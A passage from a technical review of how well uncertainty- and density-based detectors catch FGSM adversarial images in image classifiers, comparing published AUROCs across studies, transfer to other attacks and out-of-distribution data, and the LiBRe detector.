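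The network's design may have contributed, because dropout acted only on the part that Smith and Gal had retrained, and every run therefore used the same image features. Mutual information could measure disagreement between runs about how to classify those features, but not uncertainty about whether the features were right. The design can't be the whole explanation either, because the same network did noticeably better on BIM.

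The network was more certain about BIM images than about ordinary photographs, so entropy ranked them in almost exactly the wrong order. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of about 93%, well above that of mutual information. On FGSM, however, the reversed score would reach at most 57.4%, so entropy is nearly useless against FGSM in either direction.

BIM images had lower entropy than ordinary images but higher mutual information. Smith and Gal attribute this to the ordinary photographs, many of which were ambiguous to the network. Those photographs have high entropy, but the runs give similarly uncertain predictions for them. A BIM image has less total uncertainty, but more of it comes from disagreement between runs.

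### FGSM against Bayesian networks

When a network's answer is an average over many runs, it isn't obvious which gradient FGSM should use. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compute the loss from the averaged probabilities, using 100 runs. If pₜ is the probability that run t gives the correct class and Jₜ is that run's loss, the gradient is

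(Σₜ pₜ ∇Jₜ) / (Σₜ pₜ)

This is a weighted average of the runs' gradients. A run that gives the correct class a probability of 90% has nine times the weight of one that gives it 10%, so the attack focuses on the runs that still give the correct class a high probability. FGSM then takes the sign of this average as usual.

Rawat and colleagues attacked four kinds of Bayesian network trained on MNIST, one of which used Monte Carlo dropout. They measured predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of runs that disagree with the most common label. As ε grew, all three scores rose, but accuracy fell quickly, so averaging over weights didn't protect the networks. The scores also rose when the FGSM images were generated using a separate ordinary network, and accuracy fell again.

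Rawat and colleagues concluded that such scores could support a detector, but also found that Gaussian noise affected the scores much as FGSM did. When they plotted the winning probability against mutual information, FGSM images with ε = 0.5 looked similar to images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. This supports the idea that the networks treat attacked images as far from the training data, but it is a problem for a detector that should let noisy images pass.

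The comparison also used very large changes. With ε = 0.5, FGSM can turn every black or white pixel mid-grey, which could erase a digit. Feinman and colleagues used smaller changes and found that FGSM raised dropout variance more than noise did for 79.5% of MNIST images, so the similarity may not hold for subtler attacks.

### Which kind of uncertainty works best on FGSM?

Smith and Gal's argument supports using epistemic scores such as mutual information. Tuna and colleagues compared epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, using a formula that splits the variance of a prediction into these two parts. For each class, the aleatoric part is the average of pₜₖ(1 − pₜₖ) over the runs, and the epistemic part is the dropout variance. They also tested "scibilic" uncertainty, the epistemic part divided by the aleatoric part. Other researchers had introduced it to find regions of an image that a model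 could learn to label correctly with more data.

In the two-run example, when both runs are undecided, the aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is 0, so scibilic uncertainty is 0. When the runs disagree, the aleatoric part is 0.0475 and the epistemic part is 0.2025, so scibilic uncertainty is 4.26. The two parts add up to 0.25 in both cases.

Tuna and colleagues used 50 runs and compared FGSM images with clean and noisy ones. The table shows the AUROC of each score. Fashion-MNIST is a set of greyscale clothing images in the same format as MNIST.

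| Dataset | ε | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Scibilic | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.12 | 84% | 87% | 77% | 86% |
| MNIST | 0.30 | 85% | 89% | 71% | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 | 77% | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.12 | 80% | 77% | 79% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 70% | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 71% | 69% | 68% | 70% |

Aleatoric uncertainty detected adversarial examples about as well as epistemic uncertainty, and slightly better on MNIST. Scibilic uncertainty, the ratio of the two, never beat epistemic uncertainty. If an attack raises both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, dividing one by the other removes some of the evidence of the attack.

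Increasing ε made little difference for FGSM, but it lowered the epistemic AUROC for BIM on MNIST from 93% to 60%. FGSM seems to push MNIST images into the confident region less reliably than BIM does. On CIFAR-10, no single score exceeded 71% for FGSM. A detector trained on all four scores and a measure of closeness to the predicted class reached only 72%, and Tuna and colleagues don't describe a separate set of images for testing it.

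Schweighofer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about FGSM with a different method. They start from an ideal measure of uncertainty, the cross-entropy between the predictions of the model in use and those of the true model. Since the true model is unknown, they replace it with either a single network, the ensemble's average, or every network in turn. The model in use can also be any of these three, which gives nine measures.

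One of them is the standard measure, which splits predictive entropy into average entropy and mutual information. Another compares each network with all the networks, including itself, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For two networks that answer (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), this pairwise disagreement is 1.32 and the mutual information is 0.495. The pairwise measure has no upper limit, unlike mutual information.

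They attacked one network with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and kept only the successful attacks. The ensemble's total and aleatoric uncertainty detected these attacks best, and the epistemic scores did worse. With PGD at the same ε, the epistemic scores did best. The attacked network's own entropy was worse than guessing on PGD, because PGD had made that network more confident than it was on clean images.

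A plausible reason is that a single FGSM step often leaves an image between classes for all ten networks, which raises entropy without making their predictions differ much. PGD makes the attacked network confidently predict a wrong class. The attack doesn't use the other networks' gradients, so some of them may still predict the correct class, which makes the ensemble's predictions differ. Smith and Gal's results fit part of this explanation, since mutual information detected BIM examples much better than FGSM examples.

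Smith and Gal's results on cats and dogs don't fit the finding that entropy detects FGSM, because entropy did slightly worse than guessing. The choice of unattacked images could matter. Schweighofer and colleagues compared attacked images only with clean images that the network had classified correctly. Smith and Gal used randomly chosen test images and added noisy ones, so their detector had to accept many images that the network was already uncertain about.

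Total and aleatoric uncertainty usually work better than epistemic uncertainty for detecting out-of-distribution data as well as attacks. Schweighofer and colleagues also tested 16 pairs of training and out-of-distribution datasets, and an epistemic score was best for only one pair. But epistemic scores did better on CIFAR-10 images with moderate corruptions such as blur, so the best kind of uncertainty depends on the type of abnormal input.

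### Rejecting uncertain answers

A detector can also use uncertainty to decide when a classifier should decline to answer. Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, built such a system for a ResNet-50 that distinguishes real photographs from AI-generated images. They trained it on the output of one image generator, Stable Diffusion, and combined six scores:

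- Predictive entropy and mutual information come from 20 dropout runs.
- Three scores use Fisher information, which measures how strongly the image would change the weights of the final layers if the network trained on it.
- The last is the variance of a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows as an image's features move away from 1,000 learned reference points.

An automated search tuned each score's weight and the rejection threshold to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones for both classes. The Gaussian process and one of the Fisher scores received large weights, and the dropout scores contributed less.

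Yumlembam and colleagues report that the combined score rejected about 61% of successful FGSM and PGD attacks, while the Gaussian process variance alone rejected up to 80%. On unattacked images from the same sources as the training data, the combined score also rejected 32.4% of the correct answers for real photographs and 33.8% of those for AI-generated images, compared with 4.1% and 1.8% for the Gaussian process variance. If the attack test used the same thresholds, the Gaussian process variance caught more attacks with far fewer false alarms. It is also the score most like a distance from the training data.

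The dropout scores did worst on unattacked images. At the thresholds chosen for them, predictive entropy and mutual information each rejected between 72% and 85% of correct answers. Yumlembam and colleagues noticed that the average entropy of the runs was nearly equal to the predictive entropy. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must have been close to zero for most images, which made it hard to separate them with a threshold.

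## Training a detector on FGSM examples and testing it on FGSM examples

A single distance or uncertainty score often separates FGSM images from unattacked ones only weakly, so many detectors combine several. The usual method is to compute these scores for a set of attacked and unattacked images and fit a small second classifier to the scores. New FGSM images are the easiest test for such a detector because it was trained on the same attack.

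### From clean images to a detector

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the classifier on a set of clean images and keep the ones it labels correctly.
2. Attack each of these images with FGSM.
3. Make a noisy copy of each one, using random noise with the same L2 length as the attack.
4. Compute the chosen scores for every clean, noisy and attacked image.
5. Standardise each score by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.
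6. Fit a logistic regression that gives high outputs for attacked images and low outputs for clean and noisy ones.
7. Choose a threshold for the output.

Feinman and colleagues drop the misclassified images in step 1 because an attacker would have no reason to alter them. Step 5 puts the scores on a common scale. If dropout variance averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, an image with a variance of 0.04 gets a standardised score of 2. The detector must apply the same average and standard deviation to every new image.

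The threshold in step 7 can be set using clean images alone. With 1,000 held-out clean images, a threshold just below the 50th-highest output gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

### How the weights combine two scores

Suppose the detector uses the standardised dropout variance, u, and the standardised logarithm of the kernel density, d. Logistic regression computes

s = b + w₁u + w₂d

and converts s into an output between 0 and 1 with 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Fitting chooses b and the two weights to minimise cross-entropy, the same loss that trains the classifier. An attack tends to raise variance and lower density, so w₁ should be positive and w₂ negative. The table uses made-up values of b = −0.7, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1.5.

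| Image | u | d | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean image | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.95 | 12% |
| Attacked, near a class boundary | 2 | 0 | 1.3 | 79% |
| Attacked, far from the wrong class's training images | −0.5 | −2 | 1.8 | 86% |
| Attacked, slightly unusual on both scores | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.55 | 63% |

The detector catches the second image because of its variance and the third because of its density. The last image is only half a standard deviation from average on each score. Its variance would give an output of 45% if its density were average, and its density would give 51% if its variance were average, but the two together give 63%. An attacked image that lands among the wrong class's training images and far from any boundary would have the same scores as the typical clean image, and no choice of weights could separate them.

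Each score has only one weight, so the detector can't learn that both very high and very low variance are suspicious. This matters for FGSM because its fixed step leaves some images near a decision boundary and others well past it.

### Results from 2017 and 2018

Three studies applied versions of this procedure to FGSM.

| | Feinman and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
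| Classifiers | Small convolutional networks, the largest with 12 layers | Convolutional networks with 5, 6 and 12 layers | 100-layer DenseNet and 34-layer ResNet |
| Attacks used for fitting | Four attacks together | The attack being tested | The attack being tested |
| Images used for fitting | Correctly classified training images | 80% of correctly classified test images | 10% of test images |

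All three treated clean and noisy images as unattacked. However, Lee and colleagues mention noisy images only for fitting the detector, and they describe their results as comparing normal and adversarial images.

The next table gives the AUROC on FGSM images in the two earlier studies.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues: dropout variance and density | 90.57% | 72.23% | 89.04% |
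| Ma and colleagues: density | 78.12% | 64.92% | 70.39% |
| Ma and colleagues: dropout variance | 32.37% | 70.53% | 86.78% |
| Ma and colleagues: dropout variance and density | 82.43% | 70.40% | 86.86% |
| Ma and colleagues: local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | 96.89% | 82.38% | 97.61% |

Feinman and colleagues fitted one detector to four attacks, which doesn't seem to have hurt its performance on FGSM. It did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and SVHN than the detector Ma and colleagues fitted to FGSM alone, and clearly better on MNIST. The networks differed, though, so this isn't a clean comparison.

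In Ma and colleagues' results for FGSM, combining dropout variance with density helped only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the combined detector was within 0.15 percentage points of variance alone, a difference too small to be meaningful with a few thousand test images. The argument for combining them was that each catches images the other misses, but density may have added so little because it was low mostly for images that already had high variance.

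LID did best on all three datasets, but its CIFAR-10 detector used 26 LID values, one per layer, while the density detector used one value from the last hidden layer. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from measuring dimensionality and how much from using more layers.

Lee and colleagues got much higher figures from larger networks:

| Classifier and dataset | Density and highest class probability | LID | Mahalanobis score |
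|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.96% | 98.20% | 99.94% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 90.13% | 99.35% | 99.86% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 86.95% | 99.35% | 99.85% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 81.21% | 99.69% | 99.94% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 89.90% | 98.73% | 99.77% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 82.67% | 97.86% | 99.62% |

The Mahalanobis detector combined scores from several layers and used the input pre-processing step. The first column needs some care, because Lee and colleagues label this detector "KD+PU" and cite Feinman and colleagues for it. "PU" stands for predictive uncertainty, but here it means the highest class probability from one ordinary run. The detector contains no dropout variance, and both networks had a dropout rate of 0. The table therefore shows that the Mahalanobis score beats density plus softmax confidence, and says nothing about how it compares with Monte Carlo dropout. (For the ResNet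 on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues print 81.21% in one place and 83.51% in another for what should be the same test.)

LID's results also differed greatly between the two studies that used it. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues found FGSM the hardest of five attacks for LID to detect, at 82.38%, and C&W one of the easiest, at 98.94%. Lee and colleagues found the opposite with a ResNet, at 99.69% for FGSM and 82.23% for C&W. So a claim that FGSM is easy or hard to detect means little unless it specifies the network, the layers and the attack settings.

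### The conflict over MNIST

Dropout variance gave contradictory results on MNIST. Feinman and colleagues found that it was higher for 92.2% of FGSM images than for their clean originals, and higher for 79.5% than for noisy copies of those originals. But Ma and colleagues got an AUROC of 32.37% when they used it to detect FGSM images, which is worse than guessing.

The two figures measure different things, because Feinman and colleagues compared each attacked image with copies of itself, while AUROC compares it with every unattacked image. This difference could explain a weak AUROC but not one as low as 32.37%. If two random images are both among the 92.2% whose variance rose, then at least half the time the first image's clean variance is at least as high as the second's. The attack raises it further, so the attacked first image has a higher variance than the clean second image. Two random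 images both belong to the 92.2% with probability 0.922², or 85%, so the AUROC against clean images must be at least half of that, 42.5%.

The same argument gives a minimum of 31.6% against noisy images. With equal numbers of clean and noisy images, the overall AUROC is the average of the two, so it can't be below 37.1%. Ma and colleagues' images must therefore have behaved differently from Feinman and colleagues', if their detector treated high variance as suspicious.

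FGSM may not have simply lowered variance on MNIST. Ma and colleagues fitted a logistic regression even when variance was the only score, and the regression can learn to treat low variance as a sign of an attack. It evidently did so for BIM-b on CIFAR-10, where the detector reached 97.32% after training on that attack. If FGSM had only lowered variance on MNIST, the regression should have reversed the score and reached about 68%.

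A possible explanation is that logistic regression and AUROC respond to different properties of the data. With one score, the regression treats high values as suspicious whenever the attacked training images have the higher average. AUROC depends only on the ranking. A few extreme values can make the two disagree, and they can do it in either of two ways:

| Variance of attacked images | Variance of unattacked images | What the regression treats as suspicious | AUROC |
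|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2, 3, 4 | High variance | 33% |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 10 | Low variance | 33% |

The published AUROCs are consistent with both rows. In the first, most attacked images have low variance, which contradicts Feinman and colleagues' finding. In the second, most attacked images have higher variance than most unattacked ones, as Feinman and colleagues found, but one very uncertain unattacked image causes the detector to get the direction wrong.

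A difference in perturbation size is easier to rule out as an explanation. The average L2 length was almost the same in both studies, 6.22 in Feinman and colleagues' and 6.26 in Ma and colleagues'. If clipping cancelled half of the pixel changes, both lengths correspond to an ε of about 0.31. *lid adversarial subspace detection* (Ma, 2018), the released code for the LID study, sets ε to 0.40 for MNIST, which would give a length of 7.9 on the same assumption. But Ma revised the code in September 2018, after the paper, and it uses pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 where the paper describes a range of 0 to 1, so it may not contain the settings that produced the 32.37%.

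Failed attacks can't explain the result either. FGSM left 11.09% of Ma and colleagues' MNIST images correctly classified. Even if the detector had ranked all of these below every unattacked image, its AUROC on the successful attacks would have been only 36.4%. Both studies also used 50 dropout runs and Gaussian noise matched to the length of the adversarial perturbation.

Differences between the networks may still explain the different results. Feinman and colleagues used LeNet, a small early convolutional network, which classified 98.7% of clean images correctly. Ma and colleagues used a five-layer network, which classified 99.29% correctly. The networks responded differently to another attack, BIM-a, under which Feinman and colleagues' network classified no MNIST images correctly and Ma and colleagues' classified 10.43% correctly.

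Tuna and colleagues provide a third measurement, an AUROC of 85% for dropout variance on MNIST at ε = 0.30, with clean and noisy images as controls. This supports Feinman and colleagues' result, so the low figure is probably specific to Ma and colleagues' network or to how the regression fitted its variances. To determine which, we would need the original variance values or a test of both detectors on the same network.

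### Choices that change the result

#### The size of the step

Each of the three studies gives FGSM results for only one perturbation size per dataset, so none of them isolates the effect of ε. The sizes do differ between datasets. Ma and colleagues report an average perturbation length of 2.74 on CIFAR-10 and 7.09 on SVHN. An FGSM perturbation can't be longer than ε√n, so these lengths imply an ε of at least 0.049 and 0.128, respectively. The released code uses 0.05 and 0.13. The SVHN images changed more than twice as much, which may partly explain why every detector in the study did better on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

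Both values exceed the 8/255 (0.031) that is now typical, and the SVHN attack was about four times that size. Zhou and colleagues' batch tests detected larger FGSM steps more reliably. If the same is true for single images, these detectors may do worse at 8/255 than the older AUROCs suggest.

Lee and colleagues' near-perfect results are hard to compare with those of other studies because they don't give the pixel scale for their perturbations. They report an average maximum change of 0.25 for FGSM on their ResNet. If the pixels ranged from 0 to 1, that would be five times the CIFAR-10 step in Ma and colleagues' study. If they were rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, it would be only slightly larger than that step.

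#### Failed attacks

Classifiers often still label FGSM-altered images correctly, and researchers have to decide whether to count those images as attacks. The choice hardly matters for Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which classified only 3.15% of FGSM images correctly, but it could matter a great deal for Lee and colleagues' DenseNet on SVHN, which classified 56.27% correctly.

If those failed attacks stayed in the test set, the Mahalanobis detector must have flagged them too. Its AUROC was 99.85%, and it couldn't have exceeded about 72% if the detector had been unable to tell the failed attacks from unattacked images. The detector would then be recognising traces of the FGSM step, whether or not the step caused an error. This is useful for knowing that an attack is under way, but less useful for deciding which answers to distrust, since more than half of the flagged answers would be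 correct.

Removing failed attacks can also make a detector look worse, as it did for Smith and Gal's mutual information score on photographs of cats and dogs.

#### The unattacked images

A detector that responds only to graininess would have an AUROC of 100% if the unattacked images were all clean, but 75% if half of them were noisy. A study that leaves out noisy images can therefore report a much higher AUROC for the same detector.

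Gaussian noise is an imperfect control for FGSM because it changes most pixel values a little and a few by a lot, while FGSM changes every value by exactly ε, apart from clipping and zero gradients. A detector with access to early layers might learn this difference in texture and perform very well without measuring the attack's effect on the classifier. Noise that randomly adds or subtracts ε at each value would be a stricter control because it matches FGSM in both the L2 norm and the max norm.

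Keeping only correctly classified images also makes the task easier, since classifiers are often uncertain about the images they get wrong. Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 15.44% of clean test images, and they discarded all of them. If a detector had a false-alarm rate of 5% on the remaining images but flagged half of the discarded ones, its false-alarm rate on all clean images would be 11.9%. A user may welcome a warning about a misclassified image, but such a warning isn't evidence of an attack.

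#### The layers

The two LID studies disagree on whether LID detects FGSM or C&W better, and their choice of layers may explain part of the difference. Ma and colleagues computed LID at every layer up to and including the softmax output, where it separated C&W images best. Lee and colleagues computed it only at the ends of blocks of layers, before the softmax output. Omitting that output could have lowered their accuracy on C&W, but it doesn't explain why their FGSM result was so much higher.

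Using more layers also gives the regression more weights to fit. The LID detector uses 26 layers and learns from several thousand CIFAR-10 images which layers respond to FGSM, but different layers may respond to another attack.

### Recent detectors and larger networks

The studies from 2017 and 2018 used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. *NCCR* (2025) also gives FGSM results for ImageNet photographs. Its detector, trained and tested on FGSM, had an AUROC of 98.13% on ImageNet and 99.74% on CIFAR-10. The better of two baseline detectors reached 97.82% on ImageNet and 89.98% on CIFAR-10. The improvement was only 0.31 percentage points on ImageNet, where the result matters more for practical use.

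*Provable Adversarial Detection* reports AUROCs mostly between 98% and 99% for an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, but this range covers six attacks and isn't specific to FGSM. The ImageNet comparison also leaves out one rival detector, which appears only in the CIFAR-10 comparison. That detector needs a self-supervised model trained on the same dataset, and training one on ImageNet would have taken too many resources.

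The closest result for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, is on MI-FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM with momentum. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests three models in the style of CLIP, which matches images with text, and two of them use vision transformers. AUROCs on MI-FGSM range from 92.39% to 99.95%. Some of these detectors were trained on MI-FGSM and others only on PGD. The unattacked images were all clean, so the figures don't show whether random noise would set off the detectors.

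A detector designed for convolutional networks may not work as well on transformers. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) applied a Mahalanobis detector to a small vision transformer and an 18-layer ResNet, both trained on CIFAR-10. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detection rate peaked at 100% on the ResNet and 50% on the transformer. The altered images weren't FGSM examples, and the transformer had only 1.8 million parameters, so the result may not hold for FGSM or for large pretrained transformers. The detectors also used different features, the layer before the output in the ResNet and a single summary vector in the transformer.

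Of these recent detectors, only *NCCR* has a reported AUROC for single-step FGSM on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues' batch test also covers FGSM on ImageNet, but it tests images in groups rather than individually.

### How many alarms are real

As the first section showed, a detector that catches 90% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate gives mostly false alarms when one input in 1,000 is attacked. In general, if a detector catches a share t of attacked images, has a false-alarm rate f, and a share π of all inputs are attacked, the share of its alarms that are real is

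tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

In that example, 1.8% of the detector's alarms are real. In a test set with equal numbers of clean, noisy and attacked images, π is 1/3, so the share rises to 90% for the same detector.

The output of the logistic regression needs the same correction. The regression was trained on data in which a third of the images were attacked, so an output of 50% means that the image's scores are twice as common among attacked images as among unattacked ones. If one input in 1,000 is attacked, the probability that this image is attacked is about 0.2%. An output of 99% corresponds to a probability of 17%.

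For half of the alarms to be real while the detector still catches 90% of attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%. The highest AUROC among the three older studies, 99.94%, guarantees only that the detector catches at least a third of attacks at that false-alarm rate, though it could catch many more. An AUROC of 99.94% leaves an area of 0.0006 above the ROC curve. If the detection rate is t at a false-alarm rate of 0.0009, it is no higher at any lower rate, so the area above the curve is at least 0.0009 × (1 − t). Since that can't exceed 0.0006, t must be at least one third.

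Measuring such a low false-alarm rate also takes far more clean images than these studies used. Ma and colleagues tested on about 1,700 clean CIFAR-10 images, which would produce one or two false alarms at a rate of 0.09%. Lee and colleagues tested on about 9,000, which would produce about eight.

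## How FGSM-trained detectors perform on other attacks and on out-of-distribution data

A detector's user rarely knows which attack to expect, so good results on FGSM images matter mainly if they carry over to other attacks. FGSM is convenient for training because a detector needs thousands of attacked images and FGSM makes each one with a single gradient computation. Using an FGSM-trained detector on other attacks relies on those attacks changing its scores in much the same way as FGSM does. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* warns that the performance of trained detectors depends strongly on the attacks used to train them.

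### Training on FGSM, testing on other attacks

Ma and colleagues trained detectors on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 and tested them on four other attacks. The table shows the AUROC of each detector. The figures in brackets are for detectors trained on the attack they were tested on.

| Score | FGSM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 64.92% | 69.15% (68.38%) | 89.71% (98.70%) | 85.72% (85.77%) | 91.22% (91.35%) |
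| Dropout variance | 70.53% | 81.67% (81.60%) | 2.65% (97.32%) | 86.79% (87.36%) | 91.27% (91.39%) |
| LID | 82.38% | 82.30% (82.51%) | 91.61% (99.78%) | 89.93% (95.87%) | 93.32% (98.94%) |

All three detectors had AUROCs above 91% on C&W, higher than on FGSM itself, even though C&W is the stronger attack. Ma and colleagues ran each attack at its default settings and didn't look for its strongest version.

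A logistic regression on density alone or dropout variance alone either keeps that score's ranking of the images or reverses it, so training on a different attack should either leave the AUROC unchanged or change it from x to 1 − x. Six of the eight transfer results for these two scores are within 0.8 percentage points of the figure in brackets, and the result for dropout variance on BIM-b is very close to what a reversed ranking would give.

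The exception is density on BIM-b, which fell from 98.70% to 89.71%. Ma and colleagues rescaled the test data to fit the training data. Rescaling attacked images separately from unattacked ones could have changed the ranking, but it isn't clear from their description whether they did this.

LID is a harder test of transfer because its detector learns a weight for each of 26 layers. Training on FGSM lowered its AUROC by 5.6 to 8.2 points on BIM-b, JSMA and C&W, so some of the weights that suited FGSM were wrong for those attacks. LID still had the highest AUROC on every attack.

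Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on larger networks and more datasets. Each cell below gives the AUROC of a detector trained on the attack in question, then the AUROC of one trained on FGSM. The first detector combines kernel density with the highest class probability.

| Classifier and dataset | Density and probability: BIM | LID: BIM | Mahalanobis: BIM | Mahalanobis: DeepFool | Mahalanobis: C&W |
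|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.80 → 3.10 | 99.74 → 94.55 | 99.78 → 99.51 | 83.41 → 83.42 | 87.31 → 87.95 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 89.69 → 66.86 | 98.17 → 68.62 | 99.17 → 98.27 | 77.57 → 75.63 | 87.05 → 86.20 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 82.06 → 83.28 | 94.87 → 92.21 | 99.28 → 99.12 | 95.10 → 93.47 | 97.03 → 96.95 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 82.28 → 16.16 | 96.28 → 95.38 | 99.57 → 98.91 | 91.57 → 78.06 | 95.84 → 93.90 |
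| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 83.67 → 68.85 | 96.89 → 55.82 | 96.90 → 96.38 | 85.26 → 81.95 | 91.77 → 90.96 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 66.19 → 43.21 | 90.74 → 84.88 | 97.15 → 95.39 | 95.73 → 72.20 | 92.15 → 86.73 |

The Mahalanobis detector transferred best, losing at most 1.8 points on BIM. LID did well on CIFAR-10, as in Ma and colleagues' test, but on CIFAR-100 it lost about 30 points with one network and 41 with the other. Ma and colleagues had suggested that different attacks produce adversarial regions with similar dimensional properties, but the CIFAR-100 results suggest that detectors can't rely on this similarity.

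Lee and colleagues computed LID and the Mahalanobis score at the same layers, so the Mahalanobis score's advantage doesn't come from having fewer weights to fit. I suspect the Mahalanobis score does better because both attacks move features away from the class means at the same layers, but the published results don't include the weights that would confirm this.

The detector was weakest against DeepFool on the ResNet, where it lost 13.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 23.5 on SVHN. DeepFool changes pixels unevenly. On the SVHN ResNet, its largest pixel change averaged 0.62, compared with 0.25 for FGSM. A detector trained on FGSM may rely more on layers that respond to a uniform shift across the image. However, DeepFool's changes were about as uneven on the SVHN DenseNet, where the same detector lost only 1.6 points, so the network must also affect detection.

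### Why the AUROC can fall almost to zero

An AUROC of 2.65% means that the detector ranked nearly every BIM-b image as safer than nearly every unattacked one. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three images of each kind have the following dropout variances:

| Images | Dropout variance |
|---|---|
| Unattacked | 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 |
| FGSM | 0.015, 0.035, 0.045 |
| BIM-b | 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 |

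1. The detector sees only unattacked and FGSM images during training. The FGSM images have the higher average variance, 0.032 against 0.020, so the regression gives variance a positive weight. From then on, more uncertainty means more suspicion.
2. On new FGSM images with the same variances, this works fairly well. The attacked image has the higher variance in seven of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of 78%.
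3. Every BIM-b image has a lower variance than every unattacked one, so the detector ranks all nine pairs the wrong way round. The AUROC is 0%.
4. A detector trained on BIM-b would learn a negative weight and rank all nine pairs correctly.

Real BIM-b images have low variance, as Feinman and colleagues also found, probably because the attack moves them far past the class boundary. Ma and colleagues ran the attack for 50 steps.

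Reversing the FGSM-trained detector's output on BIM-b would turn its 2.65% into 97.35%, almost exactly the 97.32% of the detector trained on BIM-b. Dropout variance therefore separates BIM-b images from unattacked ones very well, but in the opposite direction from the one the detector learned on FGSM images.

The combination of density and highest class probability probably failed for the same reason. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, reversing the detector's output would change its score from 3.10% to 96.90%, close to the 96.80% it reached after training on BIM. On the ResNet, the score would change from 16.16% to 83.84%, compared with 82.28% after training on BIM.

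In practice, a reversed detector is worse than none. With an AUROC of 2.65% and a threshold that lets 95% of unattacked images pass, it can flag at most 2.8% of BIM-b images, which is less than the 5% of unattacked images it flags. (If it flagged a share t of BIM-b images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag at least t at every higher rate, so the AUROC would be at least 0.95t.)

One fix is to flag unusually low variance as well as unusually high variance. By the same kind of argument, a lower threshold that flags 5% of unattacked images would catch at least 47% of BIM-b images. But it would double the false-alarm rate to 10%, and the additional false alarms would be on the images that are easiest for the classifier. A single score also can't be used to predict whether an unfamiliar attack will produce unusually high variance, unusually low variance, or neither.

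### FGSM images as a substitute for out-of-distribution data

Detectors for out-of-distribution images have a similar problem, because their developers can't know which unfamiliar images the detectors will receive. Lee and colleagues tried tuning the Mahalanobis detector on clean and FGSM images instead of out-of-distribution data. Tuning set only the weight of each layer and the size of the pre-processing step, since the class means and covariance matrices came from the training data either way.

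The table shows the detection rate at 5% false alarms, first when the detector is tuned on 1,000 images from the out-of-distribution set itself and then when it is tuned on FGSM images. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and LSUN consists of photographs of ten kinds of scene.

| Classifier and training data | SVHN | TinyImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.8% → 89.6% | 95.0% → 94.9% | 97.2% → 97.2% |
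| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.5% → 62.2% | 86.6% → 87.2% | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.4% → 75.8% | 97.1% → 95.5% | 98.9% → 98.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.9% → 41.9% | 90.9% → 70.3% | 90.9% → 56.6% |

Tuning the detector on FGSM images worked almost as well as tuning it on real out-of-distribution images for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, but the FGSM-tuned detector for the CIFAR-100 ResNet missed more than half of the SVHN house-number images. Some of these losses look small when measured by AUROC. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet on SVHN, AUROC fell only 3.6 points, from 99.1% to 95.5%, while the detection rate fell more than 20 points.

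The detector tuned on FGSM examples still outperforms simpler detectors. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, flagging images whose highest class probability was low detected only 20.3% of SVHN images. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly adjusts the input before taking the highest probability. Its detection rate fell from 62.7% to 12.2% when it was tuned on FGSM examples.

The choice of tuning images made a difference, so FGSM images are not simply another sample of out-of-distribution data. House numbers differ from CIFAR images in content, whereas FGSM changes only the fine detail of an image. The same layers can respond to both differences, as they seem to in the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, but this isn't guaranteed. Treating attacks as out-of-distribution data is therefore a reasonable way to design a score, but the resulting detector needs to be tested separately on attacks and on out-of-distribution data.

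### Training without attacked images

Another response is to train the detector without any attacks, so that it can't overfit to FGSM. Two detectors from 2021 do this in different ways.

#### LiBRe

In *LiBRe*, Deng, Yang and colleagues replace the last few layers of an ordinary trained network with 20 copies of those layers. The copies share the earlier layers, so an image passes through those only once. During fine-tuning, each training image goes to a randomly chosen copy, which helps make the copies different from one another.

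The uncertainty score is the variance of the copies' features rather than of their class probabilities. If copy t produces the features zₜ, z̄ is their average and there are T copies, the score is

U(x) = (‖z₁ − z̄‖² + … + ‖z_T − z̄‖²) / (T − 1)

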